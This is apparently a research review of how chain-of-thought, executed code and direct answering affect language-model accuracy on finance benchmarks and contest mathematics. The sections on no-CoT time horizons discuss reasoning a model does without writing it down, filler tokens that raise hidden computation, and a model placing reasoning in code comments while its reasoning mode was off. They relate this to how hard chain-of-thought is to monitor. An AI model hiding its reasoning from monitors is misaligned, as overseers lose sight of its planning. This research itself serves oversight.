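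Python could not prevent DeepSeek-R1's error on a question about soybean futures (contracts to buy at a later date). The return has three parts: the change in price, the interest on the cash deposit, and a loss from replacing an expiring contract with a more expensive one. The model left out the loss and answered 1.537% instead of 0.853%.

Some of the marked errors may not be the model's fault. In another sample, Jane buys 200 shares "at a purchase price of $40 per share" through an employee plan with a 15% discount and sells them at $55. The reference solution takes the 15% off the $40 and finds a taxable gain of $4,200. DeepSeek-R1 assumed that she paid $40, which is the more natural reading of the question, and answered $3,000.

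The researchers then split the work between two models. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned through each Hard problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned its method into a program, ignoring any numbers DeepSeek-R1 had calculated. Together they solved 209 problems (87.8%). DeepSeek-R1 alone solved 198 with CoT and 203 when it wrote its own code. In one mortgage question, DeepSeek-R1 on its own calculated that a borrower repays $4,634 of the loan in the first year, while the program gave the correct answer of $4,597.

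To address wrong formulas, the researchers retrieved three relevant functions from their library and added them to the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's PoT score on Hard from 83.2% to 91.6%, above o1's 89.1%. Adding ten passages of ordinary encyclopedia text lowered the score slightly. The gain from functions would probably be smaller in everyday use, because the team had written the new questions from the same library, so a search could sometimes return the function a question was based on.

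### Repairing the questions moved scores more than changing the prompt

Before testing any prompts, the team checked the 1,330 public problems and changed 208 of them, correcting the answer or clarifying the question. FinanceMath had the highest share of changed problems. In FinCode, a set of 47 questions, one bond problem had a reference answer of 3.77% when the true yield is 8.71%, so a model that solved it correctly was marked wrong. A question in CodeFinQA, a set based on FinQA, asked for the debt due in 2006 from a table that began in 2007.

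The team ran DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 on the original questions with the looser original marking, then on the revised questions with strict marking.

| Benchmark | Problems changed | DeepSeek-V3, before → after (%) | DeepSeek-R1, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 113 of 795 | 61.8 → 85.4 | 60.9 → 87.4 |
| CodeTAT-QA | 28 of 288 | 89.2 → 91.7 | 89.6 → 93.8 |
| FinanceMath | 60 of 200 | 58.5 → 59.5 | 71.0 → 83.5 |

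All the scores rose, although stricter marking should lower them. DeepSeek-V3 gained almost 24 points on CodeFinQA, while the largest gain from PoT among the 13 models on the Hard set was 21 points.

The corrections alone cannot explain that rise, because DeepSeek-V3 answered 188 more CodeFinQA questions correctly and the reviewers had changed only 113. At least 75 of the new correct answers were therefore on other questions. The likely reason is that the team also specified units, percentage formats, signs and decimals. In its sample revisions, a question now ends with a phrase such as "Answer as a percentage to two decimal places". Without that phrase, the expected answer could be 0.058, 5.8 or −5.81.

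On FinanceMath, the repairs increased DeepSeek-R1's measured lead over DeepSeek-V3 from 12.5 points to 24. Mismatched units could also shift the measured gap between two prompt formats.

### Chains of one to four formulas

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FinMathBench*, controlled the length of the calculation directly. They collected 148 financial formulas. For each question, a program drew random values, calculated the result and hid one of the values, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a realistic question in Chinese using the rest. This produced 424 questions with one formula. The program then linked questions so that the answer to one became an input to the next, which gave 271 questions with two formulas, 194 with three and 57 with four.

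The team tested 40 models and executed the PoT code. A reply counted as correct if any of several extracted numbers, such as the last three in a CoT reply, came within 0.1% of the reference, so the answer did not have to come last. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | One formula, CoT (%) | One formula, PoT (%) | Four formulas, CoT (%) | Four formulas, PoT (%) | All, CoT (%) | All, PoT (%) |
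|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.4 | 89.6 | 42.1 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 12.3 | 38.6 | 63.6 | 77.7 |
| o3-mini | 78.5 | 87.0 | 29.8 | 56.1 | 58.4 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 81.8 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 57.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.8 | 86.8 | 10.5 | 35.1 | 41.8 | 76.0 |

Of the 40 models, 35 did better with program-of-thought (PoT) prompts, four did better with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts, and one solved nothing in either format. Three of the four that did better with CoT solved under 6% of the questions in either format, and the fourth was DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model for proving theorems.

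Reasoning models gained more from PoT here than GPT-4o did, unlike on FinanceReasoning. DeepSeek-R1 gained 14 points, o3-mini 19 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 34, while GPT-4o gained 5. He and colleagues limited replies to 16,000 tokens and noticed that some reasoning models ran out before finishing their calculations. The values are random numbers with many digits, so a model that multiplies in text and then checks its work can use up its tokens. A higher limit could therefore shrink PoT's lead.

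Combining formulas remained difficult even with Python. GPT-4o's PoT score on single-formula questions was 81.8%. If it had the same chance of getting each formula right in a four-formula question, and the four steps were independent, it would solve about 45% of those questions. It solved 19.3%. That figure is rough because there were only 57 such questions, but the shortfall is too large to be chance.

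The researchers examined 58 three-formula questions that GPT-4o got wrong with PoT although it had solved each of the three parts separately. They found 64 errors, none of them in arithmetic: 34 wrong formulas, 18 wrong values picked from the text, 9 mistakes with units and 3 programs with invalid Python.

Two other problems lowered accuracy whatever the format. Models did worse when the unknown was unusual, such as the length of a loan instead of the monthly payment. This happened with all 40 models using CoT and 32 using PoT. Some models also changed unusual inputs to more typical values. One question gave a fund's subscription fee as 0.1089, meaning 10.89%, which is possible but far above normal fees. Of the 34 models that used the fee, 11 read it as 0.1089%.

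### Ratios from company reports, with and without working

Few finance studies include direct answering. *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes it in tests on the Cognitive Complexity Benchmark, in which models calculate 14 standard financial measures from 95 annual reports of Chinese liquor companies. The table shows average accuracy across these measures.

| Model | Direct answering (%) | CoT (%) | PoT with repairs (%) |
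|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 45.6 | 59.7 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0 | 40.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.0 | 20.9 | 27.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.7 | 67.6 | 72.6 |

The last column reports a method in which the model lists the figures and formulas it needs, writes a program from that list, and then gets up to three rounds to fix the program if it crashes or returns something invalid. CoT had no second chance, so the gap of 5 to 9 points between the two columns is the difference between this whole procedure and a single prompt. Since gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, its "direct" score also looks too close to its CoT score to reflect answers given without reasoning.

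The effect of written reasoning and code depended strongly on the financial measure. Operating cash flow, the cash that a company's ordinary business brings in, appears in the report and only needs to be copied. Qwen3-235B copied it correctly 89.5% of the time when answering directly and 92.6% with CoT. For measures that combine two financial statements, it scored 6.9% directly, 29.3% with CoT and 42.7% with code. Code made copying less accurate for the smaller models. Qwen3-32B fell from 92.6% with CoT to 68.4% with code, since each extra step adds a chance of losing a number.

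Arithmetic cannot explain some of the scores. The average time a company takes to collect its bills and the average time it holds its stock are both calculated by averaging two balances and then dividing. With code, Qwen3-235B got 67.4% of the collection-time questions right but only 3.2% of the holding-time questions. The low score on holding time must come from which figures the model or the reference answer used.

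### Programs that do not run

Zhang, Cao and Liao (2025), in *XFINBENCH*, tested 18 models on questions from graduate finance textbooks and reported that PoT made most of them worse at calculation. They traced the loss to programs that failed to run. Llama 3.1 405B did well with CoT but often wrote such programs, and its score on calculation questions without tables fell from 39.6% with CoT to 28.4% with PoT, counting answers within 0.5% as correct.

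Their conclusion depends partly on how close an answer must be to count as correct. On the questions without tables, PoT was worse than CoT for 14 of the 18 models when the answer had to match exactly, but for only 9 when it could be off by up to 0.5%. The reversal was clearest for Gemini 1.5 Flash, where PoT lowered the exact score from 22.4% to 16.4% but raised the score within 0.5% from 30.7% to 37.7%. Textbook answers have often been rounded, and written solutions tend to imitate that rounding, while programs do not. Human experts also scored lower under exact matching, at 63.8% compared with 77.6% within 0.5%.

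Zhang and colleagues also show that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. On a multiple-choice question about a graph, GPT-4o misread where two curves crossed but still picked the correct option.

*FinMMR* (Tang, E et al., 2025), a second benchmark from the FinanceReasoning team, requires models to read tables and charts from images. On its hardest problems, QVQ-72B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, scored 40.3% with CoT but 6.2% with PoT, because only 10.9% of its programs ran. The researchers suspect that training on long written reasoning had damaged its ability to write code. The other models averaged 37.6% with PoT and 36.2% with CoT, a much smaller lead for PoT than on the Hard text problems of FinanceReasoning.

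Reading the images was often harder than doing the calculation. Adding irrelevant images from the same reports lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 8 to 12 points. Some models also did well without a special prompt. On the hardest problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning scored 53.0% from the question alone, 51.0% with a chain-of-thought (CoT) instruction and 51.4% with a program-of-thought (PoT) instruction.

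### Credit card contracts

*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in these finance comparisons, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on questions about real credit card agreements. Its CreditCardQA benchmark has 1,800 questions, and the model receives the whole agreement, typically about 9,000 words. The table shows results for six of the 11 models at two tolerances.

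| Model | CoT, within 0.2% | PoT, within 0.2% | CoT, within 5% | PoT, within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 70.5 | 71.5 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5 | 70.4 | 72.4 | 76.7 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 68.9 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.0 | 72.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.0 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 75.8 |

Hiray and colleagues report that every model improved with PoT, which is true at the 5% tolerance. At 0.2%, however, GPT-5-mini lost 1.1 points. The two strongest commercial models gained 1 to 2 points at that tolerance, while Llama 3.3, an older chat model, gained 8.9 and almost caught up with GPT-5 once it could use an interpreter.

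Some settings may have favored PoT. Its prompt included a sample program, while the CoT prompt had no example, and the limit of 8,192 tokens per reply could have cut off long written reasoning. The team also marked ambiguous answers by hand, usually 30 to 100 per model, but more than 150 for Alibaba's QwQ-32B with PoT. One question asked whether the fee on a $1,000 transaction would be $5 or 5%. The model's program returned $50, which the researchers accepted because 5% of $1,000 is $50.

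They then read 50 wrong answers from gpt-oss-120b, many of which had more than one fault. In 35 the model had applied the wrong formula or contract rule, and in 27 it had missed a condition, such as a minimum fee or a deadline. Only 7 contained a calculation error, and some of those errors were miscounted days. If these 50 are typical of its CoT replies, perfect arithmetic could have corrected at most 14% of its wrong answers, or about 4 points of accuracy. It gained 2 points from PoT, which is consistent with that estimate.

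One of the questions shows how a missed rule works. A cardholder wants to withdraw cash now and repay exactly $200 in 15 days, at a yearly interest rate of 29.24%. The agreement also charges a 5% fee on cash withdrawals, which the question does not mention. With the fee, the cardholder can withdraw

200 / (1.05 × (1 + 0.2924 × 15/365)) ≈ $188.21.

Leaving out the fee gives a wrong answer of $197.63, just outside even the 5% tolerance, whether the model calculates in text or in code.

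Hiray and colleagues also estimated how features of a question affected gpt-oss-120b's odds of answering correctly. Having to compare two amounts, as in "the greater of $15 or 2% of the balance", cut those odds by about 74%, with other features held equal. Each extra calculation step raised them by about 39%, perhaps because questions with more steps spell out the contract's conditions. FinanceReasoning's difficulty score assumes the reverse, that problems with longer solutions are harder, but a short contract question can be harder if the model overlooks an exception.

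## What models can solve without writing any reasoning

Few of the tests on competition and finance problems made models answer without any written reasoning, so they do not show how much written reasoning helps a current model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers who stopped models from reasoning before they answered found that the models could still solve many contest problems. In 2022, the largest GPT-3 model had correctly answered only about one in six GSM8K problems without written reasoning.

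### Asking for a direct answer and enforcing one

Many testers get direct answers simply by asking the model for them. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times with each prompt. One prompt told the model to answer "without any explanation or thinking" and another said "Think step by step". The step-by-step prompt raised the average accuracy of ordinary chat models by up to 13.5 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The three reasoning models changed little. o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3.

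These small differences do not mean that reasoning is worth only 3 points to o3-mini, because both prompts probably produced reasoned answers.

To test a model without reasoning, the tester turns the model's built-in reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting, and requires the answer at the very start of the reply. Providers usually report how many hidden reasoning tokens a reply used, so the tester can discard any reply that contains reasoning. Safety researchers usually call this condition "no-CoT" (no chain of thought). In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff wrote separate prompts for each benchmark and restricted the form of the output so that the model had no room for working.

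A model with access to Python can write out reasoning in its code even when its reasoning mode is off. In that setup, Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly ran programs that contained long comments and printed something trivial, so its score on a set of very hard mathematics problems barely fell. A PoT score from a model with its reasoning mode off may therefore still reflect a lot of written reasoning.

### Easy contest problems, answered at once

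In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, later a co-author of the study by Ward and colleagues, measured how hard a contest problem Claude Opus 4.5 could solve without writing any reasoning. The usual benchmarks, MATH and past AIME exams, were unsuitable because Opus 4.5 had probably memorized many of the problems. It answered 80% to 90% of them correctly without writing any reasoning and did no worse on the difficult ones, whereas a model that works out its answers should do worse as problems get harder.

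Greenblatt collected 907 less familiar problems instead. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school contest, and most of the others from Hungarian high-school contests. The prompt contained ten solved examples, and Greenblatt wrote "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply, much as Ariel and colleagues later did. Opus 4.5 got 45% right without written reasoning and 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of it.

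Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems with an estimated human solving time of 3 to 4 minutes when the prompt repeated each problem five times. The model itself estimated how long each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for AIME, and no one timed students to check. If its estimates were all double the true times, these problems would take a student 1.5 to 2 minutes.

### The 50% time horizon

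Ward and colleagues applied the same idea to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and to 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. Their main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long people take on tasks that a model solves half the time. A horizon of 3 minutes means that the model has an even chance of solving a question that takes a person 3 minutes with a calculator, pencil and paper, though the model itself answers much faster.

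The calculation needs a human time for every question. Some benchmarks already had measured times, and the researchers ran small trials with people for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of real ones. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results. With *t* for the human time of a question, the chance of a correct answer is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ˢ).

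Here *h* is the horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, and *s* sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer. A later fit for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave *h* = 18.7 minutes and *s* = 0.554. On that curve the model correctly answers 80% of 1.5-minute questions, 50% of 18.7-minute questions and 20% of 3.8-hour questions.

The curve is very flat, so a small change in accuracy changes the horizon a lot. Suppose a better prompt raised accuracy on 18.7-minute questions from 50% to 55% and improved the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on all other questions. The horizon would grow by 44%, to about 27 minutes. A difference in prompts could easily explain a gap of less than a factor of two between two horizons.

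GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. The horizon doubled every 373 days on average from 2019 onward, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. That interval comes from repeating the whole calculation 10,000 times with random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and replies, and with noise added to the human times. The 3-minute figure for GPT-5.5 is rough, with an interval from under a minute to about an hour.

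Ward and colleagues also measured question length in tokens, as a check that does not depend on human times. They had o3-mini try each question eight times, used the length of its shortest successful reasoning, and dropped the questions it never solved. GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of solving questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens of reasoning, and this token horizon doubled every 437 days.

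The trend also changed little when the researchers added tasks with longer outputs, used only questions with measured human times, or left out any one model. In separate subject areas, the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days. These checks support the slope of the trend better than its level. They cannot rule out that memorization raised the scores, because some of the benchmarks test recalled facts. Other factors likely lowered the scores, since reasoning models rarely have to answer at once in training and a better prompt might improve their accuracy.

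Safety researchers track this horizon because they often check a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous planning, and they can't see steps the model doesn't write down. Ward and colleagues judge that a 3-minute horizon might be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction, but probably not for it to make complex long-term plans.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the same team tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released, and described the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Because OpenAI does not let users turn off this model's reasoning, the team set reasoning effort to low and added a system prompt telling it to "emit the final answer as the very first token" of its reply. The replies contained essentially no reasoning tokens.

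The table compares GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on three of the mathematics benchmarks and on two other tasks that need many consecutive steps. GSM1k is a set of new school word problems in the style of GSM8K. The 897 competition problems are labeled "ryan_math", so they are almost certainly Greenblatt's.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 500 | 100 | 100 |
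| GSM1k | 1,205 | 84 | 97 |
| Competition problems | 897 | 39 | 77 |
| Chains of lookups | 1,000 | 63 | 100 |
| Hash | 1,500 | 4 | 20 |

The two models were tested under different conditions. GPT-5.5 answered each question eight times with some randomness, while GPT-6 Astra answered once and had the new system prompt, which the team found helpful. Some of the 38-point rise on competition problems may come from that prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45% on these problems in Greenblatt's test, more than the newer GPT-5.5 did here. That difference may also come from the prompt, since Greenblatt's included ten solved examples.

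GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which made its horizon very hard to estimate. The curve needs questions that the model often fails, and the suite has few long ones. The answer therefore depended on how the team dealt with the shortage:

| Benchmarks used (short answers only) | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 as they stood | 2.5 hours |
| The 31, plus ten imaginary benchmarks that the model fails completely | 18.7 minutes |
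| Only those on which the model's results varied | 9.2 minutes |

The imaginary benchmarks stand for tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours. GPT-6 Astra would presumably fail such tasks without reasoning, but the team used ten of these benchmarks only to balance the ten that were too easy. With other numbers of imaginary benchmarks and other task lengths, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. The team settled on a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour and thought 15 to 40 minutes most likely. A reader could fairly conclude from the data only that the improvement was large but of unknown size.

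The estimate from mathematics alone is firmer because the model still failed 23% of the competition problems. The fitted horizon on those problems was 15.2 minutes, and the median over random resamples was 24.3 minutes, with an interval of 17.1 to 41.2. The fitted value lies outside the interval, which can happen when the curve is this flat. Most of the problems take a person 10 minutes or less, so both estimates rely on extending the curve beyond most of the data.

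The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own test on competition mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the institute's result as 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute warned that the new figure may be too high if GPT-6 Astra had seen some of the problems in training. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the model also improved from 63% to 100% on chains of lookups and completed ten steps in a row without an error.

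### Filler text and repeated problems

Adding text unrelated to the problem can raise a model's accuracy even when it writes no reasoning. In the team's tests on GPT-6 Astra, the user's message ended with the numbers from 1 up to some limit, and the system prompt explained that these were filler. The model had to answer immediately afterwards. The table shows how filler changed its accuracy on the competition problems, which was 77.1% without filler.

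| Filler counts up to | Change (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.1 | +0.3 to +3.9 |
| 50 | +6.5 | +4.5 to +8.6 |
| 100 | +9.5 | +7.5 to +11.5 |
| 500 | +12.4 | +10.0 to +14.6 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 | +9.4 to +13.9 |

Greenblatt had found a smaller gain for Claude Opus 4.5, whose accuracy rose from 45% to 51% with filler that counted to 300. Accuracy was 50% with rows of dots, and 51% with either meaningless Latin text or the problem repeated several times in the prompt. For weaker models, repetition usually helped more than filler did.

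In 2022 Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before answering and found no real improvement over direct answering. In Greenblatt's tests, the oldest model that clearly gained from having the problem repeated in the prompt was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. One explanation is that newer models can use the extra positions in the text for calculation they don't write out.

The gain could also come from the prompt's wording, since offering extra space to think may suggest that a correct answer matters. After a reader raised this objection, Greenblatt varied the description of the filler for Opus 4.5 and found that it made almost no difference. The results for GPT-6 Astra also suggest that wording doesn't explain the gain. Prompts that counted to 10 and to 500 both announced the filler, but the gain was 10 points larger with the longer count.

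Ordinary sensitivity to the prompt also affects accuracy. On 106 strategy questions with numerical answers, filler that counted only to 10 lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 14.2 points. With filler up to 500, the loss was only 3.8 points, too small to tell from chance. More room for calculation cannot explain the large loss from counting to 10. Filler therefore seems to have both a helpful and a harmful effect, and the helpful one is much larger on competition mathematics.

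### How much is left for written steps to add

A model that already scores high on direct answers has little to gain from a CoT prompt or built-in reasoning. In 2024 tests by Sprague and colleagues, CoT raised average accuracy on GSM8K by 52 points. GPT-6 Astra got 97% of the similar GSM1k problems right without reasoning, so reasoning could add at most 3 points. On the competition problems, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 45 points. It can raise GPT-6 Astra's by at most 23, or at most about 10 if the direct prompt includes filler.

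As models improve, the gap between direct answering and CoT tends to shrink on any fixed set of problems, but the hardest problems that models can solve with reasoning have moved further beyond those they can solve without it. Ward and colleagues compared their trend for direct answers with one for software tasks on which models could reason at length. The horizon for the software tasks doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as for direct answers. The two trends were similar until GPT-4 and then diverged. GPT-6 Astra's jump may have reversed some of that separation, but its horizon is too uncertain to tell.

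None of the 37 benchmarks in the GPT-6 Astra test covers financial calculation. The model scored 100% on arithmetic but only 20% on the hash benchmark, which the team lists among the tasks that need one step after another. The arithmetic score therefore doesn't establish that current models can do financial calculations without written steps or Python. A compound-interest problem with an 84th power, or four linked formulas with many-digit inputs, is probably harder than the arithmetic benchmark and easier than the hash benchmark. A direct-answer test on FinanceReasoning or FinMathBench, with the reasoning-token count checked for each reply, would show how accurately models solve such problems.

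## Theories of why written steps and executed code help

Researchers have offered four explanations for why written steps and executed code improve accuracy. Written steps may let a model do more calculation in sequence. Executing code may prevent the errors that accumulate in a long solution. Models may do best in formats they saw often in training. Writing code may also help because it makes a model name its quantities and put its steps in order. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they imply different results for code that is never executed.

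### A fixed number of layers for each token

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Each layer can use only the output of the layers below it, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so writing out steps lets the model do more calculation in sequence.

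Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives a formula for the longest chain of basic operations in one pass:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ *w* + log₂ *n* + 17),

where *w* is how many numbers the model keeps for each token, *n* is the length of the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, *w* = 4,096 and *n* = 131,072 has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. Redwood found that depth had grown little in openly available models in recent years, and that developers had instead added sequential calculation by having models write more reasoning.

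### What no model can do in one pass

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, proved a limit on what a transformer can do without written steps. They treat one pass through the model as a shallow circuit, a network of simple logic gates with the same number of layers however long the input is. A task's ceiling is the best accuracy that any such circuit of reasonable size can reach.

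Under the paper's main theorem, a model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling if its written steps are replaced by something chosen without looking at them, such as filler or a copy of the question. This holds however the model was trained. If the model scored 100% with its own steps and the ceiling is 2%, the replacement lowers its accuracy by at least 98 points.

A card puzzle shows which tasks have a low ceiling. Five cards lie in the order A B C D E. Move X takes the first card and puts it in third place, and move Y takes the third card and puts it last. The moves X, Y, X give

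A B C D E → B C A D E → B C D E A → C D B E A.

The moves X, X, Y give C A D E B instead. Both lists contain two X's and one Y, so counting the moves is not enough to find the final order. A model that writes down the order after every move only has to apply one move at each step, while a model that must answer at once has to combine all the moves inside its layers. The second model could merge neighboring moves in pairs, which takes seven rounds for 128 moves, but longer lists need more rounds and the number of layers is fixed.

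These moves can produce 60 different orders, and the system of rearrangements is called A₅. He, Fan and colleagues show that for long random lists of such rearrangements, the highest possible accuracy is barely above 1 in 60, the accuracy of guessing. For adding up many turns of a clock hand, it is 100%, because only the total matters.

The proof for A₅ depends on a conjecture in complexity theory, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which was still open when the paper appeared in September 2026. It also assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows slowly with the length of the text. A related result needs no conjecture. If the precision is fixed, the model cannot reliably tell in one pass whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

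The researchers trained small transformers on the A₅ task. With written steps, the models solved every list of up to 128 moves. With the steps replaced, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, where guessing would score 1.7%. Models trained to answer directly could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

### How far the limit explains real scores

The theorem also applies to code that is never run. A program for the card puzzle is a copy of the list of moves followed by a short loop, which a shallow circuit could write. He, Fan and colleagues prove that text a shallow circuit could write cannot raise accuracy above the ceiling either. A model that writes the program and answers immediately therefore stays under the ceiling, while an interpreter carries out the moves one by one. The theorem fits the planning test by Sprague and colleagues, in which writing a program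 and answering at once helped much less than writing one and working through it.

The theorem is much less informative about ordinary mathematics problems, because it describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. For inputs of any one length, a large enough circuit could store every answer. The accuracy ceilings on MATH and AIME are unknown. When the researchers erased the written reasoning of four open models, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 points, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024. These losses show that the models relied on their text, but that would be expected under any of the explanations.

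Some results suggest that models fall well short of what their layers allow. Without written steps, Qwen3 models scored at most 3% on the card-type task, even with only four moves, and did equally badly on the clock-type task, where the theorem sets no limit. The small transformers also failed when they wrote down only every second result, although combining two moves takes little computation in a single pass.

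Compound interest is a similar case. Raising a number to the 84th power takes 83 multiplications one after another, but only eight with repeated squaring, since 84 = 64 + 16 + 4. Shallow circuits can multiply, so the theorem does not rule out a direct answer to a short financial calculation. If models get such answers wrong, it is more likely because they have not learned to do the calculation in one pass.

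The theorem still allows filler to help. Filler gives a model more positions to calculate in but no extra sequence of steps, so it can raise a score that is below the ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's gain from filler on competition problems fits this. The model's large improvement over GPT-5.5 without reasoning is harder to explain. Redwood considers a deeper architecture a possible reason why GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, but the cause is unclear.

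### Errors that accumulate

Written steps also have a drawback, because each one can be wrong. If each of a solution's *n* steps is right with probability *p* and the errors are independent, the whole solution is right with probability *p*ⁿ. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument, which also assumes that one wrong step always makes the answer wrong.

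| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

An interpreter removes errors in calculation but not errors in setting up the problem. Suppose a model sets up a problem correctly with probability *s*, does each of *n* calculations correctly with probability *q*, and writes a program that runs with probability *r*. Its accuracy is then *s* × *q*ⁿ with written steps and *s* × *r* with executed code, so code is more accurate whenever *r* is larger than *q*ⁿ.

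For example, if *s* = 80%, *q* = 98% and *r* = 97%, text would score 65% and code 78% on problems with ten calculations. With two calculations, text would score 77% and code would still score 78%. The FinanceReasoning results follow this pattern, with a large gain from code on Hard problems and almost none on Easy ones. The formula also covers QVQ-72B-Preview, most of whose programs failed to run.

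Neither format can score above *s* in this model. Wrong formulas and misread figures cause errors in both, as the error counts on finance problems show. Executing code can even make these mistakes harder to notice. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) tested a language model with Python access on the 60 AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. In 36.0% of its wrong responses, the code ran but its logic was wrong, and the model tended to accept the output without checking it. Crashes were sometimes more useful because the error message led the model to revise its code.

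Moving more of the work into code leaves fewer places for errors in the text. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes a model trained to work this way. On one AIME 2026 problem, the only algebra the model did in text was rewriting *a* + *b* + *ab* as (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) − 1. It then calculated the answer in code and checked it with more code.

### Models that correct themselves

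The simple formula predicts that long solutions should almost always fail, but those written by reasoning models often succeed. gpt-oss-20b scored 91.7% on AIME 2025 without Python, and it writes over 20,000 tokens for a typical AIME problem. If each token could independently ruin the answer, the model would have to make fewer than five such errors per million tokens to score that well.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the formula fails because most tokens are easy and a few key ones decide the answer. The paper therefore gives the two groups separate error rates. Under that model, a long solution is no more likely to be wrong than a short one with the same number of key tokens.

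Models can also correct errors in their reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports a test in which researchers planted errors in a model's reasoning and let it continue. Every model tested, including ordinary chat models, recovered in some cases. On MATH-500, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B recovered about as often as the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. One chat model stopped to point out that "the discount is 30%, not 50%".

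Checking earlier steps can make a long solution much more likely to be correct. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time but later repairs nine in ten of its errors, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of finishing 50 steps correctly rises from 0.5% to 60.5%. Because later text can correct earlier errors, writing more can lower the risk of a wrong answer instead of raising it. This may be why Python helped gpt-oss-120b less on AIME 2025 when the model reasoned for longer.

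Self-correction works less well when a model makes the same mistake on every attempt, as seems to have happened in the voting test on FinQA.

### Steps that training has made familiar

Written steps might help because a model has seen each small step many times but has never seen the question next to its answer. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of asking for the climate of France's capital. Pages about France name Paris as the capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few connect France directly to its capital's climate. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" lets the model combine two facts it knows well.

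The same idea works with probabilities. Suppose that half of all regions are coastal, that 90% of coastal regions and 20% of inland ones have mild weather, and that grapes grow in 80% of mild regions and 10% of harsh ones. A model has read about coasts and weather, and about weather and grapes, but never about coasts and grapes together. Going through the weather, it can work out the chance of grapes on the coast:

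0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%.

Without that step, it may fall back on how common grapes are overall, which is 48.5%.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for a simple chain of variables, estimating through the intermediate steps is less biased than estimating directly if the training data shows only neighboring variables together. They then trained small transformers on artificial data with 100 yes-or-no variables and never showed some pairs together in training. Intermediate steps clearly improved predictions for those pairs when each training sample covered a small group of closely related variables. The steps helped little when each sample showed nearly all the variables or when the groups did not match the true relationships. Steps through irrelevant variables did not help.

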